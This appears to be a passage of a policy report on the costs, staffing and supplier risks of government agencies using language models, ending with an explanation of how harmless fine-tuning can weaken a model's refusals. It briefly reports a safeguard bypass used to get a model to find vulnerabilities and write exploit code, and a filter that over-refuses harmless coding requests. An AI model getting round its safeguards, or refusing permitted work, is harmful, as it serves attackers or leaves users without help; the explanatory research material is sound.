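Reasoning, by contrast, raises the bill. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and companies generally bill it as output, as Google does. If a model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token reply, the agency pays for 40 million output tokens a day instead of 10 million. At $10 per million, its yearly bill rises from $80,300 to about $190,000. For a similar reason, the Basel-Stadt team switched off a model it hosted. When the agency runs its test, it should record how many tokens the vendor bills and use that number in the formula, because the length of the finished letters may be a poor guide.

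An agency also has to check when prices will change. Google has announced that the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on January 1, 2027, so next year's budget would run out in the summer if it were based on this year's invoices.

### The in-house bill

The yearly cost of an in-house system is

hardware price ÷ years of use + power and hosting + staff + tuning rounds per year × cost per round.

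A "round" here means preparing examples, training the model and testing the result. The figures below for hardware, power and salaries are assumptions for the worked example. Server prices vary a lot by supplier and month, so an agency should replace these figures with its own.

Suppose the benefits agency buys two servers with eight graphics processors each, at $250,000 per server. Spread over five years of use, the purchase costs $100,000 a year. One server drafts the replies. The other trains and tests new versions of the model and takes over if the first breaks down. A server that draws 8 kilowatts day and night uses about 70,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $10,500 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling, rack space and a maintenance contract might bring the running cost to $20,000 a year per server.

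The agency also employs three technical staff at $180,000 each, including pensions and overheads. The reason for three comes up below.

The cost of each tuning round is mostly caseworkers' time. If staff clean and check 3,000 old letters at five minutes each, they spend 250 hours, and grading four versions of the model takes another 60. At $60 an hour, a round costs $18,600, so two rounds a year cost about $37,000.

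Computing is a small expense by comparison. Lu and colleagues list about 76,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) for a 70-billion-weight version of SEA-LION, which trained mainly on 200 billion tokens. At the same rate, three passes over the agency's 5 million tokens of old letters would take about six GPU-hours. Small jobs run less efficiently, but even ten times as much computing would fit into a night on the spare server. Lu and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers of very large models use 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final training run when experiments are included. The benefits agency should expect failed attempts too, but these would mainly take up staff time.

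The result depends heavily on how much one server can do. The Lisbon team's machine produced roughly 400 output tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model, enough for about 69,000 replies in 24 hours, ignoring the time spent reading prompts. The example assumes a newer, faster server that drafts 200,000 replies a day when it runs through the night. The agency would have to confirm this figure with its own prompts before buying anything.

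| Yearly cost | 20,000 messages a day | 200,000 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Power, hosting and maintenance | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Three technical staff | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Two rounds of tuning and testing | $37,000 | $37,000 |
| **In-house total** | **$717,000** | **$717,000** |
| API at $2 / $10, with one technical post | $260,000 | $983,000 |
| Hosted Nemotron 3 Super, with one technical post | $187,000 | $248,000 |

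At its present volume, the agency would pay about 10 cents per reply to run its own model, nearly three times as much as to use a good commercial one. With ten times the mail, the in-house cost would fall to 1 cent per reply. The in-house system would then cost $266,000 a year less than the mid-priced API, but still almost three times as much as the hosted open model.

The assumed hardware costs are probably not overestimates. AWS lists an hourly rate of $23.50 for dedicated capacity to run a customer's tuned version of Llama 2, Meta's model from 2023. That comes to about $206,000 over a full year, far more than the $70,000 a year assumed for each owned server. The comparison is rough because the rate is old and AWS doesn't specify there how much work one unit of capacity can do. Renting can still cost less for an agency with regular office hours, which would spend $47,000 a year at the same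 rate if it paid for only 2,000 working hours.

### Where the routes break even

The API route also needs staff, and the calculation should count only the extra people that the in-house route requires. The break-even volume, in messages per day, is

(in-house total − cost of the staff the API route needs) ÷ (365 × API cost per message).

In the example, the API route needs one technical post, so the numerator is $717,000 − $180,000 = $537,000. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a message costs 1.1 cents. Dividing $537,000 by 365 × $0.011 gives a break-even volume of about 134,000 messages a day, nearly seven times the agency's daily mail.

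The break-even volume changes whenever API prices do. At GPT-5.6 Terra's old price it was 98,000 messages a day, and OpenAI's price cut in July raised it to 123,000. If an agency had bought servers in June because it forecast 110,000 messages a day, the API would have become the cheaper option within weeks. An agency that invests in hardware for five years is betting that API prices will stop falling, and there has been little sign of that.

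Staff numbers matter even more than prices. The next table keeps hardware, power and tuning costs at the same $177,000 a year and changes only how many more technical posts the in-house system needs than the API route.

| Extra technical posts | Break-even against a $2 / $10 model | Break-even against an $8 / $40 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44,000 messages a day | 11,000 messages a day |
| 1 | 89,000 | 22,000 |
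| 2 | 134,000 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 179,000 | 45,000 |

Compared with the cheaper model, each extra staff post raises the agency's break-even volume by about 45,000 messages a day. A business case that leaves out staff, perhaps because the IT department is expected to absorb the work, can make an in-house system look sensible at a third of the volume needed to justify it. At a lower salary of $100,000 a post, two extra posts still give a break-even of about 94,000 messages a day. This does not change the conclusion for a medium-sized office.

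The last column assumes that the open model could replace one of the strongest commercial models, which is a lot to assume. It may pass the agency's test for drafting short letters, but then a cheaper commercial model would probably pass too, and the open model should be compared with that one.

In this example, the in-house system never breaks even against a hosted open model. A server running at its full 200,000 replies a day costs 0.096 cents per reply in hardware and power, while AWS charges 0.093 cents for the same reply from Nemotron 3 Super. The cloud company keeps its machines busy with work from many customers. The agency would have to keep its own server busy day and night to roughly match that price, before paying any staff. Even if the server were twice as fast as assumed, the agency would need nearly 3 million messages a day to cover the cost of the extra staff and the spare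 machine.

Security approval used to be a weakness of hosted open models for federal work. In June 2026, AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that these models had been approved at FedRAMP High, the program's strictest level, and at two of the Defense Department's levels for sensitive data. This removes one of the better reasons for a US agency to buy its own servers.

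Hosted tuning is cheap too. AWS charges $80 an hour to tune the open model Qwen3 32B by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer's scoring program rates the model's answers. Ten hours of training would cost $800. Using the tuned model then costs $0.20 and $0.78 per million tokens, or about $7,200 a year for the benefits agency. However, somebody has to write a scoring program that can tell a good benefits letter from a bad one, which is harder than collecting examples. AWS also lists the service only in its ordinary US regions.

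AWS advises public bodies to make the same calculation, comparing cumulative API spending with the full cost of hosting. It concludes that in many public-sector cases the best balance is a mid-sized open model that the agency adapts and runs in its own cloud environment. AWS sells that arrangement and gives no figures for it. The worked example supports part of the advice, since renting capacity for an open model looks better than buying machines at almost any volume. But paying per token looks better still unless the agency needs control over the copy it uses. An agency that wants its own servers will usually have to justify them on grounds other than cost, such as the ability to keep working if a supplier withdraws.

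### The people an in-house system needs

The work divides into seven roles. In a small team one person fills several roles, so the table lists a main person and a backup for each.

| Role | Work | Still needed with an API? | Main person in-house | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Strips names from letters, checks examples, keeps the searchable rulebook current | Yes, except for training examples | Data analyst | Machine-learning engineer |
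| Training | Runs the tuning and keeps a record of every version | No | Machine-learning engineer | Systems engineer |
| Evaluation | Maintains the 300-message test and organizes the caseworkers who grade it | Yes, in full | Data analyst | Machine-learning engineer |
| Serving | Runs the machines and the serving software | Only the program that sends requests | Systems engineer | Machine-learning engineer |
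| Security | Controls access, reads logs, installs patches | Yes, but with far less to patch | Systems engineer | Machine-learning engineer |
| On-call cover | Responds when the system fails | Lightly, to warn caseworkers and contact the vendor | All three in turn | The other two |
| Named owner | Decides whether the system goes live and when to switch it off | Yes | A senior manager in the benefits service | A deputy |

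Using a commercial API removes training and most of the serving work, but the agency still has to evaluate the model, and agencies tend to underestimate that work. The vendor doesn't know the housing rules and won't notice if a new version of its model starts giving last year's earnings limit. Agency staff have to repeat the evaluation each time the model changes, whether they use an API or their own fine-tuned model.

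An in-house system seems to need at least three technical people to survive a resignation. With two, the one who stays has to run the servers, retrain the model and answer every alarm, without a holiday, until a replacement arrives, which in government can take many months. With three, the remaining two can cover every role under the arrangement in the table. The next tuning round would probably be late, but the mail would still get drafts. Losing the machine-learning engineer would hurt the most, since that person backs up four of the roles, so the agency would do well to have the systems engineer run at least one of the two tuning rounds each year.

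The API route needs two people who each spend about half their time on it, which adds up to one full-time post. If one leaves, the other still understands the system.

The number of staff needed depends on the hours of service. If the benefits agency's model fails at seven in the evening, there is little effect until caseworkers arrive the next day, and they can write replies by hand. But a chatbot that answers citizens at night needs someone to watch it. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 4.2 posts, without allowing for leave or illness. Most agencies would settle for having staff on call at home, but with a team of three, each person would be on call every third week.

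Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier model project by months or even years. They mean training very large models from scratch, where much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Tuning an open model with a LoRA adapter is more routine, and a new engineer can learn much of it from good notes. Losing an engineer is therefore a smaller risk for the benefits agency, but only if its staff write those notes.

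The US federal government has had difficulty recruiting technologists. In early 2025 it closed 18F, a team of software developers and designers in the General Services Administration (GSA), and 21 staff of the former US Digital Service, a similar team, resigned together. It has since tried to hire technologists again through the Tech Force scheme. FedScoop reported in November 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, had 500 Tech Force engineers, roughly half its initial goal. If all of them worked on in-house language models, they could fill about 170 teams of three across the federal government, but most presumably have other work.

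Agencies could get around the shortage by sharing a team. Suppose ten agencies, each with 20,000 messages a day, use one in-house platform and split its annual cost of $717,000. Each would pay about $72,000 and keep one technical post for its own data and tests, bringing its total to $252,000. That is slightly less than the $260,000 each would spend alone on the mid-priced API. Germany's federal administration has taken this approach with KIPITZ. Sharing makes an in-house system affordable for agencies that could not staff one alone, although each would still spend about $65,000 more a year than with the hosted open model.

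A shared platform also has to be good enough that people use it. In a Thomson Reuters study from July 2026, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved. If caseworkers find the official model clumsy and paste a claimant's letter into a public chatbot instead, the agency loses the privacy it paid for an in-house system to provide.

### Programs that lasted and one that closed

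Singapore's SEA-LION has lasted since 2023, and Lu and colleagues explain how its design changed. The team trained its first models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, from scratch, partly to learn how and partly because the license of Meta's first Llama model barred commercial use. By the second version, more open models had permissive licenses, and the leading developers were training on far more data than the team could legally obtain. The team therefore adapted open models instead, with 8 billion to 70 billion weights.

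The team reduced the fourth version to 27 billion weights. Users in Southeast Asia had preferred smaller models because they cost less to host and run. Even a national program with its own researchers chose the size of its model based on running costs, and a benefits office should do the same. If Gemma 4 31B passes the agency's test, the agency has no good reason to pay for the hardware that a 120-billion-weight model needs.

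Lu and colleagues describe New York City's chatbot for legal questions as an internally developed system that cost over $600,000 to build and that the city shut down after it gave unreliable advice. However, the city built the chatbot on Microsoft's cloud AI service and did not hold any weights, so the case is weak evidence against open-weight models. It is stronger evidence against neglecting evaluation. The benefits agency could employ its three technical staff for a year with $600,000, but that spending would not protect it if nobody checked the answers against the law before the public saw them. Lu and colleagues suggest that a reliable commercial model with controlled retrieval may be the safer choice for such a service. That may be right, but retrieval alone would not have replaced the missing checks.

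GSA's USAi falls between the two routes because the government runs the platform, but agencies use it to reach models from several companies. It was free at first, but Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reports that since about the start of September agencies have had to pay a platform fee and the cost of their model usage. GSA has kept the program, but agencies that adopted it when it was free now have to budget for it, and they were also facing higher prices from the companies.

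### The end of the one-dollar offers

For about a year, US agencies had little reason to work out any of these costs, because no in-house system could match the price of commercial AI. Under a purchasing program called OneGov, GSA arranged for AI companies to give federal agencies access to their products for almost nothing. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini, and FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) gives a range of $0.47 to $1 for the best-known products. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

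The offers for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were due to expire on September 30, 2026. In September GSA announced that OpenAI would move to usage pricing from October 1, with 50% off tokens for 27 months and no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can also use the agreement. Anthropic extended its old offer by a month and then moved to usage pricing too. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic's new terms give federal agencies 40% off tokens, also with no minimum. Google has instead extended its $0.47 offer again, until February 28, 2027, as Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

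The new federal discount roughly doubles the break-even volume for an in-house system. If the benefits agency were American and used GPT-6.2 Sol with the 10% FedRAMP surcharge and the 50% discount, it would pay $121 a day, or about $44,000 a year. An in-house system would break even at around 275,000 messages a day, counting the third server needed to handle them.

Usage pricing also makes the bill hard to predict. Wilkinson cites the analyst firms Gartner, which says that vendors are not open enough about how they count and bill tokens, and Forrester, which found that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. The benefits agency is fairly safe from this because its token use depends on how much mail it receives. If an announcement about housing benefit doubled the messages for a month, the API bill for that month would double, while an in-house system would work through the queue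 more slowly at no extra cost. An agency that gives a thousand employees an open-ended assistant has much less idea of what it will owe, and should set a monthly limit for each user from the start.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in March 2026 that the promotional prices hid the real costs. According to FedScoop, Tillipman's main worry is that staff will get used to one product and build their work around it. When the price rises, the agency then has to pay for the disruption of leaving as well as for a replacement. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning about suppliers who bid below cost to win a foothold. Tillipman urged agencies to use the promotional period to "secure terms and build the capacity to walk away."

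The argument also applies to skills. An agency that pays a dollar for a finished product has no reason to hire a machine-learning engineer, and the staff who might have learned to run a model spend the year learning one vendor's software. At renewal, the agency can't credibly threaten to do the work itself. This seems plausible but is hard to measure, because nobody can count the engineers agencies would otherwise have hired. The federal government had also lost many of its technologists before the offers began, for unrelated reasons.

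The officials who used the offers saw them differently. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), Geoffrey Sage of NASA's procurement office credited them with helping the agency prove the value of AI while balancing speed and cost, and Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, argued that government employees need room to experiment and take small, reversible risks. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts, but expected prices to rise eventually. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly said the program had helped agencies plan for continued use and understand how the tools could support their staff.

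The experiments were worth having at a price no agency could have obtained on its own. GSA estimates that the AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access. This probably overstates the benefit, since few agencies would have bought a license for everyone at the normal price. OpenAI counts only a little over 1 million users across federal, state and local government.

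So far, the renewals have also gone better than Tillipman feared. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered large discounts without a minimum order, perhaps because they compete with each other and with cheap open models. But the discounts are percentages, so what an agency pays still depends on the list price, which the company sets.

Whether the promotional year left an agency in a stronger position probably depends on what it recorded. An agency that logged its messages and tokens can use the formulas above to calculate what each route would cost. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to have this kind of usage data at renewal, and an agency without its own figures would have to accept theirs.

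Keeping an alternative available costs much less than running it. The benefits agency could rerun its 300-message test on a hosted open model every few months, using about 28 cents' worth of tokens and 15 hours of caseworkers' time each time. If the open model scores close to the commercial one, the agency will know before its next negotiation that it could switch, and roughly what switching would cost.

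## Planning for a supplier that withdraws or changes the model

A tested alternative is useful in price negotiations, and it matters even more if the supplier withdraws the current model. Checking a drafted reply takes a caseworker at the benefits agency about three minutes, so 20,000 messages a day need 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people. If the agency lost its model overnight, caseworkers would have to write each reply from scratch. That might take ten minutes per message, or 3,333 hours a day, which would need 417 people. The agency would be nearly 300 people short, and the backlog would grow every day.

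### Ordinary ways to lose a rented model

The most predictable change is the retirement of an old model version. Companies stop offering old versions because each one occupies machines that could run a newer model, and they usually announce the date in advance. If a vendor gives 60 days' notice, the agency has that long to repeat its 300-message test on the new version, adjust its prompts and get the security office to approve the change. Once the old version is retired, the agency can no longer re-run old decisions on the model that helped make them, which matters for audits.

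A model's retirement is harder on an agency that has tuned it through a vendor, because the tuned version is retired along with the base model and the agency has to tune a newer one. If the vendor no longer accepts new tuning jobs, which will be true of OpenAI's self-service platform from January 2027, the agency has to rebuild the model elsewhere.

A vendor can also change its terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention of customer data, saying it needed the data to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. An agency whose privacy rules forbid an outside company from keeping claimants' letters would have had to stay on an older model. Vendors can also raise prices, as federal agencies found when the one-dollar offers ended. An agency usually has weeks or months to react to any of these changes. But government orders can take effect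 the same day, and two of them affected Anthropic's customers in 2026.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the US government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. Anthropic supplied it jointly with AWS and the data-analysis company Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the law firm Goodwin. Until the dispute, Claude was the only AI service the Pentagon allowed for confidential work, as heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reports.

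The dispute was about how the customer could use the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

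The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose but that suppliers had to allow all lawful uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic held that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to supply its tools.

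On February 27, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Claude immediately. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day and gave the Pentagon up to six months to change suppliers. The Treasury, State and Health departments said they were complying, and GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from its main purchasing schedule. Some of these civilian agencies had presumably used Claude for office work, and they lost it because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance that didn't involve them.

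Hegseth made the label formal on March 3, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by September 2. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures |
| August 27 | The same court | Lin rules for Anthropic and blocks the label permanently |
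| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | A panel upholds the label by 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no proper chance to respond. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the government argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into its deployed models, but Lin found that it had none. She also thought that the threat to compel supply and the continuing talks about using Anthropic's newer Mythos model did not fit well with a fear of sabotage. Her ruling covered the orders of eight civilian agencies too, but the Pentagon could still lawfully choose another vendor.

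The appeals court's majority accepted the Pentagon's main argument. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges took seriously the possibility that a heavily restricted model might stop working during a military operation, and they rejected the claim of retaliation. On October 20, seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the Pentagon had announced the penalty first and found its reasons afterward. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected in November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing.

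Whether or not this label is justified, any agency that rents a model could share the majority's worry, because a supplier's usage limits restrict what the customer can do. But the Pentagon kept using Claude for months after calling it a risk, and the difficulty of leaving explains this better than a fear of sabotage does.

### Why leaving took so long

The military and its suppliers had built Claude into many systems, including Maven, the Palantir platform that helps analysts sort intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the move off Claude was about two-thirds complete. On September 10 he put it at 90%, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The work on Maven had finished months earlier, and he expected the rest to be done by the end of September. The Pentagon stopped using Claude more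 than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk gives a later deadline of September 29, so the length of the overrun depends on which deadline is used. Either way, the exit took about seven months.

Scientific American explains why replacing a model is slow. Staff have to disconnect systems from the old model one at a time, and the new model has to pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified network. An expert it interviewed said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. Users who have learned over months where to look for one model's mistakes also have to learn again, because each model makes different kinds.

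The replacements came from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael said the change was going very well and that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude. He was responsible for the move, so he had an interest in presenting it well. He was more critical of the Pentagon's original approach, and said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

The benefits agency has one drafting system instead of dozens of classified ones, so it could probably change models in weeks if a replacement already had security approval. The courts would not help it much. Lin's final ruling came six months after the original order and did not require anyone to keep using Claude.

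### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defense received Mythos. Three days later, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

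The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could do the same. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process.

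On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back to Anthropic's own services on July 1, after 19 days. Customers who reach Claude through AWS, Google or Microsoft, as many public bodies do, had to wait longer.

The model that returned also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a stricter filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and the service passes these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agency that had pinned its model version would still have noticed the change, because pinning fixes the weights but not the vendor's filters. Drafts of benefit letters would probably have come out the same, but the agency's programmers might have had requests sent to the weaker model.

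The practical damage outside the United States was small. One British member of parliament complained that hospitals had suddenly lost Fable 5, but they had had it for only three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Haiku and Sonnet, kept working throughout. Foreign governments were alarmed by how quickly Washington could act. Nolan (2026) collects the reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argued that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

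The European Commission had proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, before the order. The act would grade cloud and AI services on four levels of sovereignty so that no supplier could switch off sensitive public work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, suggested that Europe should concentrate on smaller, efficient models instead of trying to match the largest American ones. This seems the better use of money for work like the benefits agency's, because medium-sized models did well in the German and Portuguese tests.

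### Whether open weights solve the problem

Holding the weights protects an agency from some of these events.

| Event | Rented commercial model | Open weights already on the agency's machines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retires the version | The agency moves by the developer's date | The model keeps running |
| The developer changes its terms | The agency accepts them or leaves | The license on the downloaded copy usually still applies; new versions may have other terms |
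| The developer adds a stricter filter | Answers can change without warning | No change |
| A foreign government restricts exports | Access can end the same day | The model keeps running, but the next version may not arrive |
| The agency's own government bans the developer's models | The agency has to stop | The agency has to stop |

The last row is easy to overlook. The agencies' own government issued the February 27 order, and a similar order against a Chinese developer, for example, would also apply to a model on an agency's own servers. In a dispute over usage limits, open weights would have helped only if their license set no such limits.

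Open weights do protect an agency against a supplier recalling its model. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose many signatories include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, opposed restrictions on open models but conceded that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." The letter listed this as a risk because nobody can recall a model that criminals have modified. For an agency worried about its supplier, this lack of control is the main attraction of open weights.

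A stored model does not change after download, but agencies replace their open models often, as Basel-Stadt's list of retired models shows, and each replacement depends on somebody still publishing weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbing foreign access to the companies' most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

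On October 16, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. It exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology already public through open-source releases, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. Public comment closed on November 15, and final rules are to follow.

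Those exemptions favor API access, whereas a cautious agency would want to run the model itself. A foreign office could keep sending its documents to a Chinese company's API, while a future model that it could run on its own machines might need an export license. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interpreted the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

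China's draft export controls may have only a modest effect on open-weight releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report, describes the outright bans as applying to models trained on sensitive national data and to agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. The category of cyber tools is vaguer. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, which strong general models can also do. Yet Z.ai made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model downloadable within days of the announcement. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) had pointed out in August that observers had predicted a crackdown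 since early 2025 and that the releases had continued.

The American supply is uncertain too. In 2024 members of Congress proposed the ENFORCE Act, which could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing weights, as CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) explains. The debate over restricting open weights resumed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Evaluators ranked it behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AKE's *China* (2026), and people in Washington asked whether open weights should face controls like those on advanced chips.

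Supporters of restrictions on open-weight models point out that users can strip the safeguards from a published model and retrain it for harmful purposes. Opponents answer that American limits would let Chinese developers dominate the market. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, compared with less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. It is not yet clear which side will prevail, so an agency should plan as if either the American or the Chinese government might restrict new releases during the life of its servers.

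Such a restriction would affect the benefits agency less than it would affect a cybersecurity team. The agency needs a model of 30 to 70 billion weights that writes clear letters, and it would never run the models that worry governments most. Kimi K3, for example, would fill about 1,400 gigabytes of graphics memory even at half a byte per weight, roughly 30 times what the Lisbon team's compressed model needed. If the largest developers stopped releasing open models, Apertus, from Switzerland, would remain available. A model from 2026 should still draft acceptable letters in 2029, because retrieval supplies the current rules. A cybersecurity team facing attackers with newer tools could not wait that long for a new model.

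### A continuity procedure

The same procedure works for both routes, with small differences.

1. Keep a second model ready, from a different developer and preferably under a different government's control. An agency outside the United States that rents an American model could use an open-weight model hosted in its own country. An agency that runs its own model could hold a small contract for a commercial API. The second model needs security approval in advance, since that was one of the things that slowed the Pentagon. Retesting it every three months costs about $3,600 a year in caseworkers' time.

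2. Send the second model some real work. If it drafts 5% of the mail, or 1,000 messages a day, the connection stays in use and some caseworkers learn its typical mistakes. On the hosted Nemotron model this would cost about $340 a year.

3. Keep everything except the model in the agency's own files, including the prompts, the rulebook, the graded test and the cleaned training letters. The agency's software should treat the choice of model as a setting, and staff should keep a tested prompt for each model, because wording that suits one can confuse another. The cleaned letters are worth more than the adapter. Cleaning makes up $15,000 of the cost of a tuning round, so an agency that keeps its letters can retune on a new base model for about $3,600 and a night of computing.

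4. Store the weights of at least one open model that has passed the test, whichever route the agency uses. At two bytes per weight, a 31-billion-weight model takes 62 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. The license text, the matching version of the serving software and a checksum (a short code that reveals any change to the file) belong with it. Someone should load the copy and run it once a year. An agency without servers could rent them in an emergency, for about $17,000 a month at AWS's listed rate for dedicated capacity.

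5. Write the exit into the contract. Useful terms include six months' notice before a version retires, notice of changes to filters and data retention, a right to leave without penalty if the usage terms change, and the return of logs and, where possible, tuned weights. Contractors should have to name any model inside their products and be able to replace it. No contract can override an export order, though it can settle who pays for the move. US agencies also have to fit these terms around a standard GSA clause.

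6. Check for unannounced changes. Running 50 fixed messages through a rented model every week costs about 55 cents at mid-range prices, and a person can compare the new drafts with the old ones in an hour or so. An agency that holds the weights needs this check only when it updates its own software.

7. Rehearse the switch once a year by running a full working day on the second model. The agency should also decide in advance which mail comes first if both models fail. Its 125 caseworkers could write about 6,000 replies a day by hand, less than a third of the total, so letters about evictions and stopped payments would have to go ahead of routine questions.

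## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

Fine-tuning a base model on an agency's letters can weaken the model's safety training, even if none of the letters contains anything harmful. Researchers measure the damage by giving the model harmful requests before and after tuning and reporting the violation rate, which is the share of those requests the model complies with. Many also measure over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero.

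### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

For each past message, the training program calculates how probable the model makes the caseworker's reply, and then it adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

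sum over all examples of −log p(reply | instructions, message; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the downloaded weights and p for the probability the model gives the reply. If the model gives the next word of a letter a probability of 0.5, that word adds −log 0.5, or 0.69, to the sum. If a small change to the weights raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds 0.11.

The formula has no term for harmful requests, so two changes to the weights that make the letters equally probable get the same score, even if one leaves refusals intact and the other halves them.

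The changes also affect much more than letters, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A LoRA adapter has the same problem because it adds its correction, BAx, whatever text x represents. Every letter answers the message, so a model that becomes slightly more inclined to answer straight away fits all the examples a little better. The data contain no refusals to counteract this.

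Fine-tuning may slightly weaken a model's tendency to refuse with no visible effect at first. Suppose that, when someone asks for something dangerous, the model scores the opening of a refusal 2 points above the opening of an answer. The odds of a refusal are e raised to the power of that gap, so a refusal is about seven times as likely as an answer, or 88%. If tuning shrinks the gap by 1 point, the chance of a refusal falls to 73%. If tuning shifts it by 3 points, the answer scores 1 point higher and the chance of a refusal falls to 27%. If the software always picks the most likely opening, the model would refuse every time after the 1-point shift and never after the 3-point shift.

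### The 2023 experiments

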